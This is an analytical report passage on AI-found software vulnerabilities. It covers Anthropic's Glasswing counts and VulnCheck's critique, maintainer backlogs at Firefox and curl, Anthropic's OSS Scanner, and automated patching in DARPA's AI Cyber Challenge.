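The 530 reports in the table are not all among the 1,094 confirmed flaws, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them everything without an outside check. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these unchecked reports, and the model rated 175 of them high or critical. If all 175 are among the 530, only about 355 serious flaws had been checked externally before Anthropic reported them to maintainers.

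Reviewers confirmed that 62.4% of the findings they checked were serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and concluded that it was on track for nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious as the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing candidates, the true number is lower.

### VulnCheck's count

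VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026) is much less favourable. In it, Patrick Garrity reports that Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic listed 7,349 in its public ledger and marked 217 as fixed. He also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Both companies have a commercial interest in how these findings are seen. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities matter, so it benefits if people think most AI findings don't, while Anthropic benefits if people think they do because it sells the models.

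Garrity's percentages are correct, apart from some confusion over duplicates. He gives their number as both 1,654 and 1,670, but only the lower number fits his other categories. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says less than 0.5% of all findings were fixed, but 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57%.

The bigger problem is comparing fixes with the 37,966 findings, which are unchecked candidates. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic's dashboard, updated on 2 November, lists 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 fixes, almost three times as many fixes as the ledger (Anthropic, 2026).

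| Count of fixes | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 5,087 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger: 217 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Dashboard: 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% |

Anthropic does not explain the gap between its two counts of fixes. Delay may explain part of it, because the ledger names a flaw's project only after the disclosure window closes. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in early September. Most of those 421 should have been in the ledger 45 days later, but by November it had gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard had gained 208. Garrity's list of 442 CVEs also suggests that the ledger's total of 217 is too low, although a CVE number doesn't prove that a fix exists.

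Anthropic counts a ledger entry as a duplicate if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates therefore reflect sloppy bookkeeping, or a model reporting one bug several times, and aren't direct evidence of what outsiders are doing. VulnCheck's Garrity appears to have misread them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withholds them.

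His doubts about quality are more convincing. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real, but that figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how many findings were useful. Garrity also looked at published findings whose severity both the model and the maintainer had rated. He found that the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

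The two known exploited flaws are harder to interpret. Garrity sees them as evidence that attackers have little use for what Anthropic finds. But the number could also be low because maintainers published fixes before attackers knew about the flaws, which is what Anthropic would hope for. The true number may also be higher, since some exploitation goes unnoticed.

Neither count covers all the repairs. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners find and fix in their own products, which may be most of them. In May, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. Some open-source maintainers publish fixes without announcing them, and Anthropic has to search for those itself. Outsiders can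 verify little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was glad about the findings but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on 11 November. In May, it had given three reasons for the low number of fixes: the 90-day window had only begun, Anthropic was probably unaware of some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the oldest reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, almost 1,000 of those reports would still have no known fix more than five months later, though some of them presumably didn't describe real flaws.

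### The backlog as a queue

If maintainers receive 20 findings a week and can deal with 25, a busy week creates a backlog, but they soon clear it. In the standard queueing model, where findings arrive at random and take varying amounts of work, maintainers finish dealing with the average finding about a day and a half after it arrives.

Now suppose AI raises the number of findings to 200 a week and the number maintainers can handle to 50. The maintainers work twice as fast, yet the backlog grows by 150 a week, or 7,800 a year. If they take findings in order, one that arrives at the end of the first year waits three years.

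Anthropic's totals show a similar pattern. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the weekly rates are averages over the 164 days between the two dates.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
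| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Reports without a known fix increased by about 126 a week. The real backlog is smaller than the count of these reports, because Anthropic doesn't subtract the ones maintainers reject. curl's maintainer, for example, has rejected more than half of those he has assessed. But there is also a much larger backlog earlier in the process, of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed.

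A backlog of this kind can stop growing, because a scan of old code eventually runs out of flaws to find. If the projects in the example contain 10,000 flaws that the model can find, the scan ends after 50 weeks. By then maintainers have fixed 2,500, and they need almost three more years to fix the other 7,500.

The order in which maintainers fix findings can matter more than how many are waiting. If only 10 of the 200 weekly findings are serious, maintainers with capacity for 50 can fix all 10 straight away, provided they know which ones they are. Exaggerated severity ratings do damage because maintainers who can't trust them have to examine all 200 findings first, which uses up the time for repairs.

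### When discovery is the limit

In Anthropic's open-source work, checking and repair are clearly slower than discovery. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how discovery can instead be the slower step. In its model, new flaws appear at random, defenders take some time to find each one, and found flaws wait in a queue for repair. Attackers who know about a flaw attract others to it. Risk is measured as the average number of times attackers exploit a flaw before defenders repair it.

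The average number of exploits stays finite only if the rate at which attackers multiply, κ, is smaller than both the rate at which defenders find an existing flaw, δ, and the defenders' spare repair capacity, μ − γ. Here μ is the number of flaws defenders can repair per unit of time, and γ is the number of new flaws that appear in that time. The attackers' rate κ equals λ − θ, where λ is how fast each attacker attracts another and θ is how fast attackers carry out their exploit and leave.

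The paper compares a starting case with one in which AI doubles the speed of attackers and defenders alike:

| | Starting case | Both sides twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, λ − θ | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity, μ − γ | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | no upper limit |

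Doubling the repair rate increases the spare capacity sixfold, because the number of new flaws stays the same. The discovery rate only doubles, and the number of attackers now grows at a faster rate. The average number of exploits per flaw has no limit because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to collect a very large number of attackers, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly. More repair staff would not help, since the defenders don't know about these hidden flaws. With a discovery rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same formula gives about 13 exploits per flaw.

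These rates are invented, and the number of real attackers can't grow without limit. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. The result also depends on AI not adding new flaws. If γ doubled too, to 1.6, spare repair capacity would be only 0.4, and both discovery and repair would be too slow.

Still, the distinction is useful for deciding who needs a model like Mythos Preview. A volunteer with 40 unread reports needs help with fixes, and Anthropic says its partners now write some fixes with the model. If nobody has ever scanned a hospital device's code, its maker may have the staff to fix flaws but not know what they are.

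### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

Giving defenders early access does the most good when attackers would soon have found the same flaws. Fixing a flaw that attackers would never have found prevents little harm, and once the fix is published, they can learn of the flaw and exploit it as an n-day (a publicly known vulnerability) on systems that haven't been patched.

Two studies that predate current AI models estimated how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017) examined about 200 zero-day exploits from a private source and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated a rate of 15 to 20% a year for a much larger set of vulnerabilities, mostly from browsers and Android.

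Much of the difference is probably because the studies collected different kinds of flaws. Skilled exploit developers had kept the RAND flaws secret because they were valuable, and such flaws tend to be hard to find. The other study used flaws that people had reported, which are likely easier to find. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw without disclosing it.

AI could push the rate well above either estimate if similar models tend to find the same flaws. The Glasswing data contain two hints of this. Garrity identified 18 published findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 fixed entries in the ledger at the time. Others had presumably discovered most of these flaws, though programmers sometimes remove a flaw by accident while rewriting code. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates, more than a fifth of its entries, also suggest that Claude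 models repeatedly find the same bugs, but this is weaker evidence about attackers, who may use other models and methods.

Nobody has published a direct test that gives the same code to several unrelated models and counts how many of the serious flaws more than one of them finds, though such a test would be simple in principle. Until someone runs one, any estimate of how many attacks Glasswing has prevented is a guess.

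### Choosing who goes first

The best argument for giving a select group early access is that some organisations can protect far more people than others. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, or the Linux Foundation's developers fix one in Linux, everyone who installs the update is protected from that flaw without needing access to the model. A small group is also easier to vet, and each additional member gives intruders another place where they could steal access.

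A head start also makes defenders more likely to find each flaw first. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the probability that they do is δ / (δ + α), where δ is the rate at which defenders discover the flaw and α is the rate at which attackers do. With the starting rates of 0.25 for defenders and 0.40 for attackers, the probability is 38%. Doubling both rates leaves it unchanged, but doubling only the defenders' rate raises it to 56%. Restricted release is an attempt to raise only the defenders' rate for as long as possible. It is unclear how long that lasted, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April score of Mythos Preview on AISI's first cyber range, and Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

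Organisations without early access can also be worse off for a while. Attackers can turn any fix that a participating company publishes into an n-day exploit within hours, and one Palo Alto Networks release after the project began contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Large companies with their own security staff can probably keep up. A small clinic without early access now has more urgent updates to install, and attackers can read the same updates. This is a good reason to help such organisations install fixes, and perhaps to release fixes in fewer batches, but a weak reason to leave the flaws in place, at least if attackers would soon have found them anyway.

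Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing at that point were at most about one in a thousand of these. Several of the original partners sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, so early access may have been a commercial advantage as well as a public service. At first the partners were limited in what they could share, but Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that by late May Anthropic had allowed them to share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers.

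It may be a mistake to admit projects based only on how important their software is. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used a publicly available model, less capable than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while maintainers had fixed 97 of Anthropic's open-source findings. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination. A project with millions of users and one unpaid maintainer gains little from a model that finds 50 more flaws unless someone also pays for the repairs. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can pay for drafting a repair but not for the maintainer's time to review it.

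Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. It now reviews every application for the top tier with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and may withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The summer's suspension order showed that the US government can cut off foreign defenders along with everyone else, so a European power company that builds its security work around the model needs a plan for suddenly losing access. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be better suited to run such projects in the long term. Letting that body decide who gets access would address some of the complaints about favouritism, but it could not guarantee access while the models run on American companies' servers.

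## Firefox and curl as receivers of AI-found flaws

Access to a good model helps a project only if somebody can deal with what the model finds. Mozilla pays engineers to work on Firefox, already had a large automated testing system for the browser, and can get fixes to most users through automatic updates. curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), lists seven people on its security team.

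### From a suspicion to a shipped fix

Mozilla tried older models such as GPT-4 on risky parts of Firefox, but they reported too many flaws that didn't exist. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the results became useful once an agent could test its own guesses. Mozilla tells the agent that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. For example, the agent writes a web page meant to trigger the flaw, opens it in Firefox and checks what happens. If the browser behaves normally, the agent changes the test or drops the idea. Mozilla runs many of these searches at once on temporary virtual machines.

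One of the resulting pages contained a table with more than 65,535 rows. Firefox stored a number about the table's layout in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a value above 65,535, so the number overflowed. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random or altered inputs, had missed this bug for years.

A working test case shows that a bug exists. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates, rate the severity, write and review a fix, test it and choose a release for it. They rate a flaw by its symptoms. For example, if a test makes the browser use memory it has already freed, they treat the flaw as serious without trying to build an exploit. This saves time and makes them less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw, but a "high" rating doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to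 combine several flaws to take over the computer.

After the release, Mozilla normally keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months, for the sake of users who update late.

### How 271 fixes fit into 423

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's statement that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla released all 271 fixes credited to Mythos Preview in Firefox 150, while the figure of 423 covers every security fix it released in April 2026.

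| Origin of the April fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Other discoveries by Mozilla | 111 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla says roughly a third of the 111 are flaws that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models, and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423 flaws, or nearly three quarters. Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

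Counting CVEs gives a very different result, because Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three of these numbers cover 316 bugs, so VulnCheck's tally of CVEs credited to Anthropic is a poor guide to how much Anthropic's models contributed to finding flaws in Firefox.

Anthropic's promotional page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* puts the 271 fixes at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. Mozilla's graph shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month through 2025, so 271 is about 9 to 14 times the usual number. More than 100 people contributed code to keep up with the increase.

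### Whether defenders can now win

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded from these results that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* also quotes him as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If so, the model is removing flaws that skilled attackers might also have found, and there may be no further set of flaws that only a machine can find.

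Any program has a finite number of flaws, but programmers change Firefox every day and can add new ones. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it goes in, which would help catch these. It also admits it hasn't found all the old flaws, and outside reports have increased. The jump from about 65 fixes a month to 423 shows that the search has improved, but it doesn't measure how many serious flaws remain.

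Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain by searching the same code independently. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and the other finds 100, with 50 found by both. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 400. The teams know of 250 between them, so about 150 remain. If the overlap were 95 instead of 50, only five or six would remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and two similar models would miss many of the same flaws, making the estimate too low. Comparing a model with people would be better. Mozilla could already do some of this by publishing how many of the 41 outside reports described flaws that its own search had found.

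Other evidence would be easier to collect. If a stronger model searches the same files with the same budget and finds fewer flaws than its predecessor did, the old flaws are probably running out. The spring's finds included bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. If most new finds were only a few weeks old, the search would have worked through the older flaws and be keeping pace with new code. The most direct measure would be the cost of a complete attack. Mozilla could give a skilled team the same budget to attack each release and record how often the team gets from a web page to control of the computer.

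For now, the best evidence for Holley's view may be the models' failure to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Researchers had escaped this way several times, so Mozilla locked the templates in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each case. When its staff read the records of the AI searches, they found many such attempts, which the lock had stopped. A change like this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, so its value doesn't depend on how many remain.

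Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They argue that defenders may benefit later, but that attackers gain most in the short term because AI cuts the cost and skill an attack needs and defenders start with fewer resources. Their argument covers everyone who has to defend a system, whereas Holley draws on the experience of a browser maker with early access to Mythos Preview. His claim is plausible for Firefox but still unproven, and Firefox's experience is weak evidence about projects with a handful of maintainers.

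### From worthless reports to too many good ones

curl started paying for reports of vulnerabilities in April 2019. By the time it stopped, on 31 January 2026, it had confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg. Language models had by then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and a possible reward made it tempting. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, one of his regular emails, he describes seven reports that arrived within 16 hours. Some described ordinary bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and it took the team a good while to establish this.

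The bad reports almost disappeared in the spring. The end of the payments may have helped, but better models are probably the main reason, because Mozilla saw the same improvement and still runs a bounty programme. The number of reports kept growing. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reports a rate of more than one a day, twice that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. On one public holiday in May, 18 arrived within 24 hours (Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

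Correct reports take more work than false ones. The team can close a false report once somebody sees the mistake. For a real vulnerability, it has to write a fix and a test, work out which versions have the flaw, and publish an advisory. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years of its bug bounty.

Anthropic's models were only one source of AI-found flaws in curl. A scan with Mythos Preview in the spring left the team with one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms, according to Stenberg, whom the blogger Michael Tsai quotes. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", SecurityWeek reports. The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI for a week, found 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week]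 June 12, 2026*. Aisle, a company that combines AI tools with skilled staff, did far better, with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, and its employees also wrote dozens of changes to curl's code.

It is hard to say how much harm these repairs prevented. SecurityWeek noted in May that there were no public reports of attackers exploiting any of curl's 188 CVEs.

### Two pauses

Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, though customers with paid support contracts would still get help. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed other people's changes and worked on neglected parts of the code.

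He knew of no attack that the pause had made possible, but said it was too early to be sure. A later report shows the danger. On 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended, Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a machine uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come on 1 July, nobody on the team would have read it for 33 days.

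The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects such as the web framework Express, followed curl's example from 17 September to 6 October. Its security group assigns CVE numbers for many of these projects, and unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and fixing. The group stopped all security work except watching its channels for emergencies. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergencies arose and that the group didn't reserve or publish any CVEs during the break. Reports kept arriving at slightly below the usual volume, so the pause mostly postponed the work.

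September was still the group's busiest month so far, with 34 CVEs, all published before the break. By 25 October the group had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. The timing of the break was partly lucky, because two weeks after it Gascón was writing an urgent patch for Node.js, the same week its developers announced the Brotli flaw.

curl's workload didn't shrink after its pause either. The September release fixed nine vulnerabilities and the October one 22, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Some of these may be reports that people held back in July.

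### Anthropic's Open Source Security Scanner

On 8 October, Anthropic launched the Open Source Security Scanner, or OSS Scanner. A maintainer enrols a project, and Anthropic scans the code on its own machines and sends the findings to the maintainer to check. According to Poireault, Anthropic launched the scanner because its reviewers couldn't keep up with the backlog of candidate flaws. The company had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding.

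curl enrolled at the end of October and received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. An early count that circulated widely covered the 34 that Stenberg had published so far. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities and six were vulnerabilities of low severity. The other nine were still waiting for a verdict, as VulnCheck makes clear. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave the result for all 45:

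| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the scanner's findings were correctly identified as vulnerabilities, but 91% were things that needed fixing. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026. The difference is partly because the curl project has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Many of the findings also involved situations that no user had run into. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

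But OSS Scanner also found the serious flaw of 15 September, before the public launch. It was only the third flaw that curl had rated high since 2021, although Stenberg thought a successful attack would be very difficult and a crash much more likely. A maintainer who leaves the programme to avoid 40 trivial reports could miss the next serious flaw.

VulnCheck's Garrity objects that the scanner moves the work of checking onto the maintainers Anthropic had promised to help, and that description is correct. The usual reply is that maintainers ask for the scan, and Stenberg acknowledges that curl did. But he also expects that someone else would have found and reported the same flaws if curl hadn't enrolled, so refusing wouldn't have saved much work. Enrolment is therefore less of a free choice than it looks, which is a good reason for Anthropic to check more of the findings itself before sending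 them.

### What a false report costs

Suppose a project receives 100 reports, each takes three hours to check, and 20 describe real flaws. Checking takes 300 hours, or 15 hours for each real flaw, before anyone has written a fix. In general, the checking time per real flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are real.

| Situation | Reports | Real | Hours per check | Total hours | Hours per real flaw |
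|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 3 | 300 | 15 |
| Half the false reports filtered out | 60 | 20 | 3 | 180 | 9 |
| Faster checks | 100 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| More and better reports | 400 | 240 | 3 | 1,200 | 5 |

The last row resembles curl's year. Each real flaw takes a third as long to confirm as in the starting case, but the maintainers have 12 times as many to confirm and fix, so they spend four times as long on checking.

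At three hours each, Anthropic's 45 reports would have taken 135 hours, which is 27 hours per vulnerability, or a little over three hours per real problem of any kind. The fairer figure depends on whether curl's maintainers would have wanted to spend time in November on the 36 bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

### What would help

Requiring proof is the remedy that takes the least effort. Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, asks for a reproducer (a script or program that the team can run to see the flaw happen) and a short introduction written by a person. Maintainers need a reproducer to test the fix, so they have to build one themselves if the report doesn't include it. Requiring one would have stopped many of the invented reports of 2025, but is less effective now that a model can make one from a prompt or two. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers, which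 showed that curl did something odd but not that an attacker could gain anything from it.

A proposed fix also saves time, even if it is only 80% right. Some of the fixes in Anthropic's reports were almost exactly what curl needed, though most repairs still took human effort. The one completely wrong report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described, so a maintainer can't accept a patch just because its explanation is convincing.

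Paid triage would move the checking to salaried checkers. At an assumed $100 an hour, the starting case costs $1,500 per real flaw, somewhat more than the roughly $1,150 that curl's bounty paid on average. Outside checkers are good at running reproducers, but they know less than the maintainers about how people use the software, and that use often determines whether a bug is a vulnerability. At an October meeting of Node.js developers, one proposal was to give triagers a lasting record of earlier cases so they don't start from scratch with every report.

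Projects can also limit how many reports arrive at once. Stenberg asks people with several findings to check first how the team wants to receive them, and he spread Anthropic's 45 findings over several days. Spreading reports out makes the work more bearable, but attackers don't have to wait. The curl project can't ignore minor flaws, because a reporter can appeal and get a CVE from someone else.

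Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so anyone can help assess them and check the fixes. Attackers can also read the discussions, sometimes weeks before the fix is released. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws and keeps the serious ones private.

Money would help a project like curl the most, because it can pay for the maintainers' time. At three hours each, one report a day takes about 1,100 hours a year, roughly 60% of a full-time job, not counting repairs. Stenberg says he is jealous of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug and then got the funding to hire several engineers. During the July pause, a support contract was the only way to get a report read, but no new company bought one. Companies get curl's fixes whether or not they pay, so each has a reason to let others pay.

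The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation body through which companies pool money for such work, is a sensible way around that problem. Giving money to curl would be awkward, though, because it isn't a legal entity or part of a larger organisation, so a grant would have to pay particular people or their employers. New staff would also need time to learn curl's 185,000 lines of C code.

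Even a well-funded curl couldn't deliver its fixes the way Mozilla does. An American power company once asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that its scanner had found on a Windows machine. He had to refuse because another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

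## Repairs written by machine

A maintainer who receives a correct report still has to write the fix. DARPA, the American military's research agency, set out to automate that step with the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest it ran from 2023 to August 2025. It asked teams to build systems that find flaws in open-source software and repair them without human help.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven of 42 teams reached the final. For about 143 hours, their systems worked on 53 tasks based on real projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws. Most were new imitations of historical flaws, because a model might have seen the originals and their fixes in training.

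The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results announced at the time. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later examined the contest's database and the teams' code and counted more real flaws. Their study is the most detailed available, but contestants and organisers wrote it.

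| | Present | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, semifinal 2024 | 59 | 22 | 15 |
| Planted flaws, final 2025 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, final (DARPA) | unknown | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, final (Zhang and colleagues) | unknown | 25 | 12 |

The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of all those planted. DARPA describes this as 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but the teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. These figures combine the results of seven systems, so no single system did as well.

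Teams earned up to 6 points for a fix and up to 2 for an input that demonstrates a flaw, since a fix saves developers more work. They got up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's alert was real. They earned up to 7 for correctly linking a flaw's demonstration, fix and alert, and could lose as many for a wrong link. Slow submissions lost up to half their value. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a related repair system, reports that the organisers ran each patch against the demonstrations that all seven teams had submitted and checked patches by hand after the contest. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. Theori, a company whose patches were right only 31.7% of the time, came third but would have come second without that penalty.

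DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award slides by programme manager Carney, shows that a "task" is any successful submission, including a demonstration with no fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,650 for each of the 54 different flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). A single system would probably spend less per flaw, because several teams often paid to fix the same one. Neither figure includes the two years of engineering beforehand.

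### Language models and older tools

All three prize winners combined language models with fuzzing and other program analysis. Atlantis, the winning system, came from Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung Research. It used several kinds of fuzzer, as well as concolic execution, which calculates the input that would send a program down a chosen path. Trail of Bits' Buttercup, in second place, split the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where the older tools were not enough. Theori's RoboDuck gave its models the most freedom.

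Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often has to be a valid document before the program will process it. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java, probably mostly because of their language models.

The final ranking mostly reflected reliability, though. Wireshark's test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which may have stopped both Buttercup and RoboDuck partway through. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in its own submission code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied basic fuzzing and a simple repair agent without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

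### How a repair system works

A repair system starts by reproducing the failure. For Larkspur, it opens an invitation with a title of 5,000 letters while a monitoring tool checks whether the library writes outside its reserved memory. Reproduction can fail even when the flaw is real. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried once discarded a correct finding.

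Next, the system locates the cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. A mail program might crash while displaying the calendar, long after Larkspur damaged its memory. The model reads the crash report, searches the code for the functions involved and sometimes runs the program in a debugger.

The repair system then proposes a change. Atlantis had eight repair agents of different designs and stopped when one of them produced a valid patch. Shellphish, a university team, kept all its candidate patches and began by submitting those that prevented the most known crashes.

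To test a candidate repair, the system rebuilds the program, reruns the failing input and runs the project's own test suite. If anything fails, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt. Better systems also try other inputs that trigger the same flaw.

After that, the system should search for new failures by attacking the repaired program. Only two of the seven teams did this with fuzzing, and Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes. As CSET points out, a failed attack is some evidence that a patch works but doesn't prove that the program is secure.

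Finally, a person who knows the project should read the change and decide whether to accept it. The contest left this step out while the systems were running, but a real project can't.

### A patch that passes every test

Suppose Larkspur reserves 256 bytes for a title, which is enough for 256 plain letters, and the repair system adds a check that rejects any title of more than 256 characters. The check blocks the title with 5,000 letters, and the test suite, which contains ordinary English titles, passes. But a typical emoji takes four bytes, so a title of 100 emoji gets past the check and overwrites 144 bytes of neighbouring memory. A fuzzer might find this if it happens to try emoji, but not if it only varies the length of the original title.

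Zhang and colleagues found many real patches like this. They gave two simpler repair agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. Claude Code produced 53 such patches, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. The other agent, a minimal one taken from Atlantis, produced 57, of which 26 (46%) were wrong.

Some of the wrong patches hid a symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others changed what the program did. One fix to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, an error that no test checked for. Another removed an instruction that released memory, so the program slowly used more and more memory.

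Atlantis and Buttercup did better, with about 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those of the simpler agents, which had to attempt every flaw, while the contest systems chose what to submit. Both simple agents also used models from 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Still, at the error rates of the two best-placed systems, a maintainer who merged 50 patches unread would merge eight to ten bad ones. An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one, because publishing it shows attackers where to look.

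Newer systems fix more of the contest's flaws, at least in their makers' own tests. *PatchIsland* reports repairing 84 out of 92. *Prism* (2026) reports repairing 77 out of 92, including 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) where the code that needed changing did not appear in the crash report, and 64 of the other 71 (90%). Locating the cause therefore still seems to be a weak point. It was in the contest too, where no team patched four endless loops in Java programs, because a program that hangs leaves little trace of where it went wrong.

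### Repairs in real projects

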